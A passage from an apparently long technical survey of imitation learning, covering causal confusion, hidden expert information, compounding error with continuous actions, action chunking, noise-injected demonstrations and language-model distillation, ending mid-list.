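When the expert acts on information that the learner lacks, behaviour cloning can produce a learner that treats its own actions as evidence about that information, and more demonstrations don't correct the error. Asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches helps if the learner can eventually work out what the expert knows. A related error can occur even when the learner sees everything the expert sees, because the learner can rely on an input that predicts the expert's actions without causing them.

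### A light that predicts braking

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two networks that learn to drive by cloning an expert. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the demonstrations well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on, so it cannot drive. The second can drive because it learns to brake for pedestrians.

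Suppose a 600-step drive includes two stretches of braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong once at the start of each stretch, when the light is still off, and once just after the end, when it is still on. That makes four errors, or 0.67% of the steps. If the best available rule for recognising pedestrians is wrong on 1% of steps, ERM picks the rule based on the light. But when the learner drives, the light starts off and only braking can turn it on, so the car never brakes.

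If the policy class contained a perfect rule, a single drive would be enough to reject the light. Without one, more demonstrations can make the problem worse. ERM may pick the pedestrian rule by luck after a few drives, but after thousands it will almost always pick the light. Recording more frames per second also makes ERM more likely to pick the light, since the light is still wrong only four times per drive.

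De Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations of five standard tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the Atari game Pong, with and without the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The rewards of networks without the extra input approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while networks with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better on held-out data but scored lower when it played.

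"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proposed searching for the inputs that influence the expert's actions. The researchers trained one network to imitate the expert with random subsets of its inputs hidden, then ran it with different subsets and used the total reward from each run to estimate which inputs to keep. On the hopping robot and a hill-climbing car, this method found the right inputs within tens of runs. Another version asked the expert about states where the subsets led to different actions. It earned more reward than DAgger on these two tasks with far fewer queries, but it didn't work on the Atari games.

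The method needs either rewards or an expert to query, and it works best when each input measures a separate thing. For images, the team first had to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. They tested the method only on tasks where they had added the misleading input themselves. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) proposed choosing which inputs to hide by varying the system's starting state, without rewards or expert queries. They applied this approach to two simple control tasks.

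### Repeating the last action

Two consecutive camera frames show whether the car is slowing down, so they largely reveal the previous action even when no brake light is visible. Drivers usually keep doing what they were doing a tenth of a second ago, so repeating the last action predicts the next one very accurately. But a car that just repeats its last action may stop at a red light and never move again.

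*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the *copycat problem*. Its remedy is to train the network, using only recorded demonstrations, to discard information about the previous action. This is simpler than searching through subsets of inputs, but it requires knowing in advance which information is misleading.

A longer input history can therefore make driving worse, even though it contains useful information about speed and other cars. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment that Wang and colleagues ran in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's past positions to the input improved predictions on held-out demonstrations, but the car then drove about half as far and collided about twice as often. The number of collisions varied widely, however.

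De Haan and colleagues attribute cloning's failure in their experiments to the learner not identifying the causes of the expert's actions. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* argues instead that the cause was ordinary distribution shift, because the learner could see every relevant variable. Cloning would then find the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every combination of inputs and a policy class that contained the expert. The paper also reports that cloning performed reasonably well when some of these experiments were repeated with better training and different networks, which suggests that limited data and imperfect training explain much of the original failure. Both sides agree that unlimited data would not be enough if the expert used information hidden from the learner.

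### When is a simulator enough?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* divides imitation problems into three regimes. It assumes unlimited demonstrations in order to separate the effects of distribution shift from those of limited data.

| Regime | Does the policy class contain the expert? | Does the expert visit all the states the learner visits? | What the learner needs besides demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
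| Easy | Yes | Not required | Nothing |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least occasionally | A simulator |
| Hard | No | No | An expert who answers queries |

In the Goldilocks regime, the learner visits any given state at most C times as often as the expert does. Its error rate on its own states is then at most C times its error rate ε on the expert's. Combining this with the recoverability bound gives a limit for cloning:

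J(π*) − J(π) ≤ C · μHε

On the 100-step road with the wide shoulder, μ is 3. If C is 20 and ε is 0.001, the loss is at most 6 points. The earlier limit was 0.3 points, for a learner with an error rate of 0.001 on its own states.

A simulator helps by making the reweighting described earlier possible. The paper's method, ALICE, repeats this reweighting each time it retrains the policy. For example, a policy that relies on the brake light keeps approaching pedestrians with the light off. The demonstrations contain a few such frames, from the moments when the driver started to brake. Giving these frames more weight exposes the policy's error without new labels from the expert.

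If the demonstrations contain no such frames, there is nothing to reweight, and the learner has to ask the expert. Even asking doesn't guarantee a small loss when mistakes are irreversible, as on the cliff road.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* also found that the standard benchmarks belong to the easy regime. With 25 demonstrations, cloning's average score was within 10% of the expert's on six of seven common control tasks. On the seventh, a four-legged robot called Ant, it was 20% below the expert's, but scores there varied greatly. These tasks therefore left ALICE almost no room for improvement, and they are a poor test of whether a method can handle the feedback that causes trouble on real roads. The paper calls for benchmarks in which the learner can't fully represent the expert but the demonstrations still cover the states it needs.

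### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

In many tasks, the expert knows a fact that stays the same throughout an episode, called a *context*, such as the weight of a load or the passenger's destination. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use an example of two boxes to explain why a hidden context causes trouble. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize.

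Suppose an expert knows which of two boxes contains a prize and always opens that one. A learner trained on the expert's records correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. But the learner has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, although the real probability is one half.

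The same error can persist even when the learner gets feedback. In another of Ortega and colleagues' examples, a player faces five slot machines. One of them, chosen at random, pays out 75% of the time, and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The learner sees every play and payout but doesn't know which machine is best.

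Suppose the learner plays machine 3 and wins nothing. Before this, each machine had a 20% chance of being the best. There are two ways to update that figure:

- If the expert had made this play, the choice itself would be evidence. An expert plays machine 3 with probability 0.6 if it is the best and 0.1 if it isn't. The probability of no payout is 0.25 if it is the best and 0.75 if it isn't. The weight for machine 3 is therefore 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and each other machine's is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The chance that machine 3 is the best rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 4 × 0.075), or one third.
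- The learner actually chose the machine without knowing which was best, so only the payout is evidence. The weights are 0.25 for machine 3 and 0.75 for each of the others, and the chance falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or one in 13.

Repeating the play makes the difference larger:

| Plays of machine 3 without a payout | Belief that it is best, counting own plays as evidence | Belief that it is best, counting only payouts |
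|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Each play multiplies the odds in favour of machine 3 by six, while a missing payout divides them by three, so every loss doubles the odds and makes the learner more confident. In Ortega and colleagues' simulation, a learner of this kind played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds. In three runs where the learner counted only payouts, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

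With c for the context, the two ways of updating are:

Counting own actions: p(c | history) ∝ p(c) · Πᵢ π*(aᵢ | sᵢ, c) · p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

Counting only consequences: p(c | history) ∝ p(c) · Πᵢ p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

Behaviour cloning learns the first version, because it predicts the expert's next action from a history in which the expert also took the earlier actions. This is correct for the expert's records, since someone who keeps playing a losing machine probably has a good reason. More data therefore only makes cloning's estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

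The earlier guarantee for whole trajectories doesn't apply here because it assumed that the same action in the same state has the same consequences for the learner and the expert. When the context is hidden from the learner, this assumption fails for the state as the learner sees it. The box the expert chooses always contains the prize, but the box the learner chooses contains it only half the time.

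Ortega and colleagues solve this by letting the learner act during training and having the expert, who knows the context, give the correct action. The learner's own action stays in the history, so the network learns how little that action reveals about the context. The procedure resembles DAgger but is needed for a different reason. DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas the bias corrected here remains under cloning however much data or capacity the learner has.

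Fixed recordings can't replace the expert's answers in general. If the recorded expert played machine 2 and the learner chooses machine 3, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would happen. Switching to a recording that starts with machine 3 doesn't help, because the best machine may have been different that day. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from such recordings an open problem, and noted that the bias may be negligible if the learner's observations quickly reveal the context.

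### Recovering from early ignorance

A learner that doesn't know the context will make mistakes at first, so what matters is whether it eventually catches up with the expert. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a similar five-machine problem over 2,000 plays, varying how often the expert makes mistakes and how reliable the feedback is.

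The learner that used only the consequences of its actions as evidence matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information. The learner that treated its own actions as the expert's sometimes matched the expert and sometimes repeated its first choice forever. A small change in the settings could switch it between these outcomes.

The slot-machine calculation suggests why. If the best machine paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a missing payout would divide the odds by 19. This outweighs the factor of six from the play, so the learner would soon try another machine. A less reliable expert also helps. If the expert played the best machine only 30% of the time and each of the others 17.5%, a play would multiply the odds by only 1.7. Swamy and colleagues found that cloning worked under a wider range of conditions when the expert made more mistakes.

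They also proved a more general result about the average loss per step over a very long episode. If a learner trains on its own states with an expert's help, this loss is at most μ times its eventual error, so early mistakes stop mattering. The result requires that the history eventually reveals the context and that the expert could recover from the early mistakes. Methods that practise in the environment and compare whole trajectories have a similar guarantee without further help from the expert. The bound for cloning instead adds up the errors from every step, and in some problems the cloned policy's average loss stays high even though its error on the expert's histories shrinks to zero.

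Swamy and colleagues then tested simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. One robot could see whether it was above or below the target, and another learned the target after 200 steps. Giving the learner the last five steps of history made cloning worse on average, but did not sharply worsen DAgger. Given enough time, DAgger also predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it.

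### Noise that neither side can see

Recorded actions can also contain disturbances that the expert didn't intend. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025), a doctoral thesis released online in 2026, covers settings with both these disturbances and expert knowledge hidden from the learner. In its main example, an airline's experts set profit margins using seasonal patterns that the learner can't see. Fluctuating operating costs, which neither the experts nor the learner can see, also affect the recorded prices.

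If these costs persist from one step to the next, earlier prices help to predict them. A cloned policy then learns to reproduce the disturbances as well as the experts' decisions. Shao's method assumes that the disturbance is simply added to the expert's action, and that disturbances k steps apart are independent. A history that ends k steps ago then contains no information about the current disturbance. The method looks for a policy π whose errors average to zero given that older history:

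E[ aₜ − π(history up to t) | history up to t − k ] = 0

One model uses the older history to predict the most recent k steps, and the policy trains on these predictions instead of the recorded steps.

Shao proved that, when rewards are at most 1 per step,

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ H² · (c·ν·e + 2b)

Here e is the remaining error in the equation above, ν measures how poorly the older history predicts the recent one, and c measures how sensitive the distribution of actions is to small changes. The last term, b, measures how much of the expert's private information the history fails to reveal. More demonstrations can reduce e but not b. Over 100 steps, a b of 0.001 adds 20 points to the bound. The quadratic dependence on H is expected of a worst-case bound for a method without interaction.

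In the pricing task and on three simulated robots, Shao's method earned more than ordinary cloning, cloning with a history, and a method that corrected only for the disturbances. Its advantage shrank as k grew, because an older history is less informative about current conditions. The user has to supply k or an upper limit on it, and generally can't tell from the demonstrations whether the chosen value is large enough.

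### An expert who knows the future

Interaction is less useful when the learner cannot find out what the expert knows. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, studied a simulated clinic that receives about 100 calls per session. The learner must assign each caller to one of four physicians or turn the caller away. Urgent patients tend to call late, so the learner needs to keep some places free.

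The experts were optimisation programs with different information about future calls. One knew every call in advance, one planned around a single forecast, and one planned for up to 30 randomly generated scenarios. Each learner trained on 4,000 simulated sessions, either collected all at once or in 400 rounds of DAgger. The table shows the average cost of the learners' decisions, mostly penalties for turning patients away:

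| Expert's information about future calls | Learner's cost without interaction | Learner's cost with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 2,137 | 1,957 |
| One forecast | 1,962 | 1,943 |
| 30 scenarios | 1,679 | 1,674 |

DAgger reduced the cost by 8.5% with the expert who knew every call, and by less than 1% with the other experts. In the non-interactive settings, the expert made only 80% of the decisions, so the data may already have included some states the expert alone would not have reached, which could have made DAgger's benefit look smaller.

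Even with DAgger, the learner taught by the best-informed expert had the highest cost of the three learners. That expert's own decisions had a cost of only 1,299, compared with 1,647 for a version of the 30-scenario expert. But the best-informed expert could safely fill a place because it knew that no urgent patient would need that place, and the learner can't infer this from the calls so far. The 30-scenario expert faced the same uncertainty as the learner, so the learner could reproduce its decisions.

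## Why is imitation harder when actions are continuous?

Imitation is harder with continuous actions because a learner almost never matches a steering angle or a motor force exactly. Its loss therefore depends on how much the system magnifies small errors. In the worst case, the loss grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the expert is smooth and the system settles by itself after a disturbance. Richer policies and more varied demonstrations can prevent this, but each works only under certain conditions.

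### When every action is slightly wrong

The earlier bounds for behaviour cloning, including the log-loss bound, rely on the learner taking exactly the expert's action most of the time. If an expert driver's steering command is 0.02 and the network's is 0.020001, the difference is too small for a passenger to notice, but the 0-1 loss counts it as a mistake. If this happens in almost every frame, the per-step error ε is about 1, and the bounds don't rule out the learner losing all its reward.

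Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner's expected 0-1 loss can stay at 1 however much data it has. This can happen even when the learner sees n exact values of an unknown function with a limited slope and can predict new values to within about 1/n. The squared Hellinger distance between two deterministic policies that always differ slightly is also at its maximum, 2, because they have no trajectory in common. Rounding actions to a grid would make exact matches possible, but it would also introduce small errors that the system can magnify.

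Simchowitz and colleagues therefore measure the training error by the size of the differences:

e = Σₕ √( E[ |π(sₕ) − π*(sₕ)|² ] ), for states on the expert's trajectories

They also assume that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and changes only gradually with the state and action. A slightly wrong action then lowers that step's reward only a little, so any large loss comes from the states it leads to.

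### Open-loop and closed-loop stability

Consider a system whose state is a single number x, which the expert tries to keep at 0. If u is the action, then

next x = 0.9x + u

In *open loop*, the actions don't respond to the state. With u = 0, any deviation shrinks by 10% per step, so the system is *open-loop stable*. A deviation of 0.01 falls to about 0.0000003 after 100 steps. If the factor were 1.1 instead of 0.9, the same deviation would exceed 1 after 49 steps.

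In *closed loop*, a policy observes the state before choosing each action. If an expert chooses u = −1.2x, the next state is −0.3x, so the system remains stable. But a learner that chooses u = 1.2x multiplies x by 2.1 at every step. A bad policy can therefore destabilise a system that is stable without control.

For larger systems, Simchowitz and colleagues compare two runs that may start in different states and receive different actions. The system is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and b < 1 such that, after t steps,

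distance between states ≤ C · bᵗ · (distance at the start) + C · Σₖ bᵗ⁻ᵏ · (difference between the actions at step k)

With C = 1 and b = 0.9, an error of 0.001 in every action moves the state by at most 0.001 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.01, however long the run lasts.

A stable expert may not be enough to prevent compounding error, because the training error is measured only on the expert's states. Once the state has moved away from those, the learner's actions may be wrong by more than 0.001.

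The learner's own closed loop must be stable. If it is, and if the learner's action changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state, the learner's loss is at most (2 + L) · C/(1 − b) times the training error e. Stability is hard to ensure because it depends on the system's dynamics, which the learner isn't given.

### Two systems with identical demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues' main theorem shows that this ignorance can be very costly, even when the system is stable both with and without the expert. The core of the proof is a pair of systems. Here is one numerical version, in which the state consists of two numbers, p and q, and the action has two parts, u and v:

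| | Next p | Next q | Expert's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.2p + 0.3q + u | −0.3p + 0.6q + v | u = −1.2p − 0.3q, v = 0.3p |
| System B | −0.95p + 0.3q + u | 0.6q + v | u = 0.95p − 0.3q, v = 0 |

Both systems are stable in open loop. In system A, p would grow by 20% per step on its own, but a positive p lowers q, and a negative q then lowers p. In closed loop, each expert returns p to 0 in one step, and q shrinks by 40% per step.

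Now suppose that every demonstration in this region starts with p = 0. Both experts then keep p at 0 by choosing u = −0.3q and v = 0. The recordings from the two systems are identical and don't show how the expert would respond to a nonzero p. A smooth learner that fits them must choose roughly u = −0.3q + a·p, where a is a guess.

The term −0.3q cancels the effect of q on p, which was the natural correction that kept system A stable. The next value of p is therefore

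(1.2 + a) · p in system A, and (a − 0.95) · p in system B

System A is stable only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and system B only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of a stabilises both. Using one expert's response to p in the other's system multiplies the size of p by 2.15 at every step. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes p grow by 7.5% per step, or about 1,400-fold over 100 steps. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it wouldn't imitate the expert's response to q.

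To introduce a small error in p, the proof starts half the demonstrations in another region. There the expert has to cancel an unknown curved function exactly to reach p = 0. The demonstrations cover this function at only a limited number of points, so the learner cancels it imperfectly and ends up with p slightly off zero.

Let eₙ be the training error that a good method can achieve with n demonstrations, which shrinks as a power of n. For every method that returns a simple policy, at least one problem in the family has an expected loss of

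J(π*) − J(π) ≥ c · min( 1.05^H · eₙ, limit )

where c is a constant and the limit depends on how sharply the learned policy can bend. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. If eₙ falls as 1/n, keeping this lower bound constant takes twice as many demonstrations for every 14 steps added to the horizon.

A policy is *simple* here if it uses only the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. The theorem holds however the learner uses the demonstrations, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning without practice, even when the learner knows the rewards. If the learner knew the dynamics, it could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

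The result is worse for systems that are unstable without the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of such systems, all of which the expert keeps stable. Every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, with any kind of policy, has a loss of at least order min(2^H · eₙ, 1) on some problem in this family. Their proof needs more state dimensions for longer tasks, and at least 43 for a task of 100 steps.

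### Less simple policies

In stable systems, a more complex policy may avoid the exponential loss. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the idea with a one-dimensional system in which the learner doesn't know the sign of one term:

next x = ±1.5x + u

Near 0, a smooth deterministic policy behaves like u = kx. It multiplies x by k + 1.5 or k − 1.5, depending on the sign, and at least one of these has a size of 1.5 or more. Several less simple policies work for either sign:

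- Alternate between u = −1.5x and u = 1.5x. One of these cancels x exactly, and the other can only triple it once before that happens.
- Remember the previous step, work out the sign from what happened, and choose the action that cancels x.
- Toss a coin at every step to choose between the two actions. The chance that x is still nonzero halves each time, although an x that survives triples. If no error can count for more than 1, an initial error of 0.001 never leads to an expected error above about 0.011.

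The coin-tossing policy adds noise whose size depends on the state. A simple policy can't do this, but a *diffusion policy* can. To train one, engineers add random noise to the expert's actions and train a network to predict that noise from the noisy action and the observation. To choose an action, the policy starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until only the action remains.

Robotics researchers adopted diffusion policies largely because they can represent several ways of doing a task. For example, if some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a network trained on squared error may average the two and steer the robot into the obstacle. Simchowitz and colleagues' work suggests that diffusion policies can help even when the expert always does the task the same way.

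They tested this on the stable system from their proof. With ordinary cloning, the error during execution grew rapidly with the number of steps, and it got worse during training even as the error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy did better, and executing its actions in blocks of four or eight did better still. But random actions eventually beat every learned policy, because the system's stability kept the random actions' errors from accumulating. Since they built this system to be hard to imitate, the test shows that these methods can avoid the theorem's worst case, but it doesn't measure how often that case occurs with real robots.

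Another of their theorems shows that randomness also has limits. For a broad class of smooth random policies, the loss on long tasks can shrink more slowly than the training error as the learner gets more data. The theorem uses a measure of loss that gives more weight to rare, large errors.

### Executing several actions at once

Under *action chunking*, a policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and executes some or all of them before the next observation. Nearly all recent large robot policies use it, sometimes acting for as long as a second between observations, during which the robot can't correct its mistakes.

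*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why action chunking can help. The system runs in open loop between observations. If it is open-loop stable, its own dynamics shrink earlier errors, and a badly chosen response to the state can't compound at every step.

The earlier system, where the next x is 0.9x + u, illustrates this. Suppose the learner wrongly believes the factor is −0.9. It then chooses u = 1.2x, expecting x to fall to 0.3x. If it observes the state at every step, its choice of u multiplies x by 2.1 each time.

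With chunking, the learner plans the whole sequence using its mistaken belief, so its actions are 1.2x, 0.36x, 0.108x and so on, where x is the last state it observed. After m steps, the true state is

(3 · 0.9ᵐ − 2 · 0.3ᵐ) · x

The deviation peaks at 2.25 times its starting size after two steps and then shrinks. With chunks of ten actions, the error still grows slightly from one chunk to the next, but with eleven it shrinks. With chunks of 20, each chunk reduces the error to 36% of its starting size. The learner's model of the system is as wrong as before, but the error no longer grows exponentially.

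Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the system is open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough, the squared difference between the learner's trajectory and the expert's is at most a constant times the squared training error, whatever the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's stability constants. The theorem also assumes that each learned chunk would be stable in some hypothetical system, which may differ from the real one, and ordinary training may not ensure this.

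The theory implies that a policy has to execute the chunk, not just predict it. On a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less. The expert was deterministic and the learner saw the full state, so hidden information was not an obvious explanation for the improvement.

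Action chunking often suits robot arms because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. The arm and its controller together form a stable system for the policy to control. Chunking greatly reduced performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without this stability.

### Hidden memory in human demonstrations

Chunking may be useful mainly for a different reason. In August 2026, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that it mostly helps robots with short memories imitate people, whose actions depend on what happened earlier.

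Suppose a person always pauses for ten steps before picking up a table leg. The camera image barely changes during the pause, so a robot that uses only the last two frames can't determine how long it has been waiting. In the data, one in ten decisions at this point is to start moving. A robot that matched this frequency at every step would wait for more than 30 steps about 4% of the time. A robot that planned the whole pause in one chunk could wait for the right number of steps and then move.

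Zeng and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks, including attaching a table leg and inserting a gear. Their diffusion policies took two frames as input, predicted 15 actions and executed between one and 15 of them. With human demonstrations, success was highest when the policies executed an intermediate number of actions. When the expert was a program whose actions depended only on information the learner also had, executing one action at a time was best or nearly best. On the table-leg task, adding hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program made an intermediate number best again.

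They also tried to reduce compounding error directly. With only 100 demonstrations from the program without hidden memory, executing four actions at a time worked best, which suggests that compounding error does matter when data are scarce. With 200 or more demonstrations, the advantage disappeared. Three rounds of HG-DAgger corrections had little effect on the best number of actions to execute at a time for either program.

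If hidden memory is the problem, giving the robot a longer history should reduce the need for chunking. In the table-leg task with human demonstrations, policies given 16 or 20 frames did best when they executed only one or two actions at a time.

A real robot dispensing a single pill succeeded in 75% of trials with two frames and eight actions, and in 90% with eight frames and two actions. With only 20 trials per setting, that gain could be due to chance. Performance fell when the robot saw twelve frames, perhaps because longer histories require more data.

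These results conflict with Zhang and colleagues' tool-hanging experiment, where chunking helped even with an expert that had no hidden memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations. Zhang's team trained on only 50 or 100 demonstrations, which may have made compounding error unusually important. Their expert also failed about 30% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs may have made its actions appear to depend on hidden information.

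A second study that month, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026), found that chunking does reduce compounding error, but that a simpler policy often does so equally well. This policy chooses a new action at every step, based on an observation from several steps earlier. It matched or outperformed chunking on 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations. The demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier, which suggests that people act with a delay.

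The one-dimensional example suggests why a delay can also limit compounding. A learner that acts on an observation from three steps ago assumes that the expert has already corrected most of the deviation, so it chooses 0.0324 times the old state instead of 1.2 times the current one. This response is too weak to destabilise the system, even though the learner is wrong about the dynamics.

Lazzati and colleagues found that delays didn't fully explain the benefit of chunking in their experiments. They argue that a chunking policy also works like an ensemble, because it learns to predict each action from observations with many different delays. When they ran such a policy one step at a time with a randomly chosen delay, it matched the performance of ordinary chunking on all their simulated and real tasks. A policy that explicitly combined several delayed predictors did better than chunking on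 many of them.

### Demonstrations with added noise

None of these policies is guaranteed to work in unstable systems, where the data have to change. In the two-system example, a few demonstrations with a nonzero p would have shown how the expert corrects it. Simchowitz and colleagues studied ordinary cloning with a smooth policy, where the expert keeps the system stable and visits states that are spread smoothly enough in every direction. They proved that the loss then grows only in proportion to H, apart from a term for rare states outside the well-covered region. This holds even if the system is unstable in open loop.

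A skilled expert's states are usually close together, because good control keeps them that way. One solution is to disturb the expert's actions during the demonstrations and record how the expert corrects for the disturbances. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served a similar purpose, but their corrections came from a geometric formula rather than from the expert.

DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes the noise resemble the learner's own errors. It trains a policy, measures how its actions differ from the expert's, and gives the noise the same pattern across the different parts of the action:

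noise covariance = α / (H · tr(Σ)) · Σ, where Σ = average of (learner's action − expert's action)(learner's action − expert's action)ᵀ

Here tr(Σ) is the total variance across the action's components, and α is a guess at the total error of the final policy. The expert then demonstrates the task with this noise, and the process repeats. The user has to tune α, and the expert has to control a system that keeps deviating from their commands.

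Zhang and colleagues found that the noise doesn't need to be matched to the learner. Their method collects all demonstrations before training, some without noise and others with random noise of a fixed size in every direction. The dataset records the expert's intended action, not the noisy one the system executed. If the expert keeps the system stable and everything is smooth, the squared trajectory error is at most of order H times the squared training error, even if the system is not open-loop stable.

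Uniform noise is enough because it moves the state furthest in the directions where errors grow quickly, so the learner gets the most data about those directions. The noise-free demonstrations matter because noise can shift the average trajectory of a nonlinear system, and a learner trained only on noisy runs might never learn the undisturbed trajectory accurately.

On HalfCheetah, this method performed about as well as DAgger and DART, although it collected all its data before training. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones gave very poor results. The experts were trained networks, however, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform noise may not suit delicate manipulation.

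*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* never disturbs the expert. It compares a diffusion policy's predictions with recorded corrections to estimate the pattern of the learner's errors, then uses a simulator to estimate their size. To do this, it adds some noise to the expert's action and has the policy denoise it, which produces a blend of the expert's and the policy's actions. It then creates artificial states around the recorded corrections and uses a simple controller to generate actions that return to the expert's path.

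In a simulated task in which a three-jointed arm reached around obstacles, cloning succeeded 68% of the time. After five rounds of corrections, HG-DAgger reached 87.3% and the calibrated method 89.3%. Averaged over the rounds, the calibrated method was 2.8 percentage points better than HG-DAgger, but it only equalled the best fixed noise level. That agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that uniform noise is enough if its size is right. Calibration mainly saves the user from searching for the right size, which fell as the policy improved. Because a planning program provided the corrections, these tests don't show how well the method works with people.

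### Noise from training itself

Even with plenty of data and a policy class that contains the expert, a trained network can perform erratically because training only approximates ERM. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, so the parameters keep moving slightly around the minimum. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) showed that these movements can have large effects once the policy acts.

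In one experiment, networks learned to copy a deterministic expert controlling a simulated walking robot for 1,000 steps, using 1,000 demonstrations. The cloning loss fell smoothly, but the total reward rose and fell sharply, sometimes after a single update. These swings persisted when every update used new demonstrations, so the cause wasn't a lack of data. Larger networks and standard regularisation, which discourages overfitting, didn't stop the swings either.

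Suppose that in a one-dimensional system, one version of a policy multiplies deviations by 0.99 per step and the next version multiplies them by 1.01. Near x = 0.01, their actions differ by only 0.0002, which barely affects the cloning loss. Over 500 steps, however, the first version shrinks a deviation to less than 1% of its original size, while the second makes it about 145 times larger. Block and colleagues proved that the loss of reward can grow exponentially with the horizon in this way, even when the cloning loss stays small.

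Much larger batches or a rapidly falling learning rate reduced the swings but made training slower or more expensive. The most effective remedy was to use a running average of the parameters:

new average = (1 − γ) · old average + γ · latest parameters

where γ is a small number. This cancels much of the random movement without changing how the network trains. It reduced the swings in every setting they tried and never hurt performance. Without it, an engineer who picks the version with the lowest held-out cloning loss may get a policy that falls over.

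Block and colleagues found a similar effect in small language models trained on children's stories. Versions of a model only a few training updates apart had almost the same prediction loss but could continue the same story differently.

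## Should a language model learn from fixed demonstrations or from its own outputs?

Fixed demonstrations seem to be enough when the model can represent the policy it copies and the demonstrations contain few errors. If either condition fails, training the model on its own outputs can work better, although the usual methods have no general guarantee. Researchers disagree about which failure explains the gains seen in practice.

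### Writing as a series of decisions

When a language model writes, each action adds a token to the text so far, so the environment is deterministic. For a maths problem, the only reward is usually one point for a correct final answer, so R is 1 however long the response is.

In *distillation*, the expert is another language model, the *teacher*, and the learner is the *student*. With supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes responses and the student minimises the log loss on them. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that this amounts to minimising an estimate of the forward KL divergence. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the responses and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the tokens. The usual objective is then the *reverse KL divergence*, which swaps the roles of the two models. For a response y, it is:

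Reverse KL = E[ log( p_student(y) / p_teacher(y) ) ], for y from the student

Both divergences are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters most when it can't. Suppose a teacher solves a problem by algebra 49% of the time, solves it by geometry 49% of the time, and gets it wrong 2% of the time. A small student can either try both methods and often fail, or concentrate on algebra:

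| | Teacher | Broad student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by algebra | 49% | 30% | 97% |
| Correct, by geometry | 49% | 30% | 1% |
| Wrong | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| Forward KL from the teacher | 0 | 0.42 | 1.57 |
| Reverse KL from the teacher | 0 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Forward KL favours the broad student because the narrow one gives only 1% probability to something the teacher does half the time. The broad student often writes wrong answers that the teacher would rarely write, so reverse KL favours the narrow one, which is the better choice here for anyone who wants correct answers.

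Whether to use forward or reverse KL is a separate choice from who writes the training text. A student can be trained with forward KL on its own responses, by learning to predict the teacher's next token at each point. This is close to DAgger. Comparisons between fine-tuning and on-policy distillation often change both the KL direction and the source of the text.

### Scoring the student's own text

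*USA* (2026), a paper on language agents, traces the method to two papers from 2024. Gu and colleagues minimised reverse KL on the student's own responses. Agarwal and colleagues grouped training on student-written and teacher-written text into one family of methods, which differ in the divergence they minimise.

A simple recipe comes from Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company published in October 2025:

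- The student writes a response.
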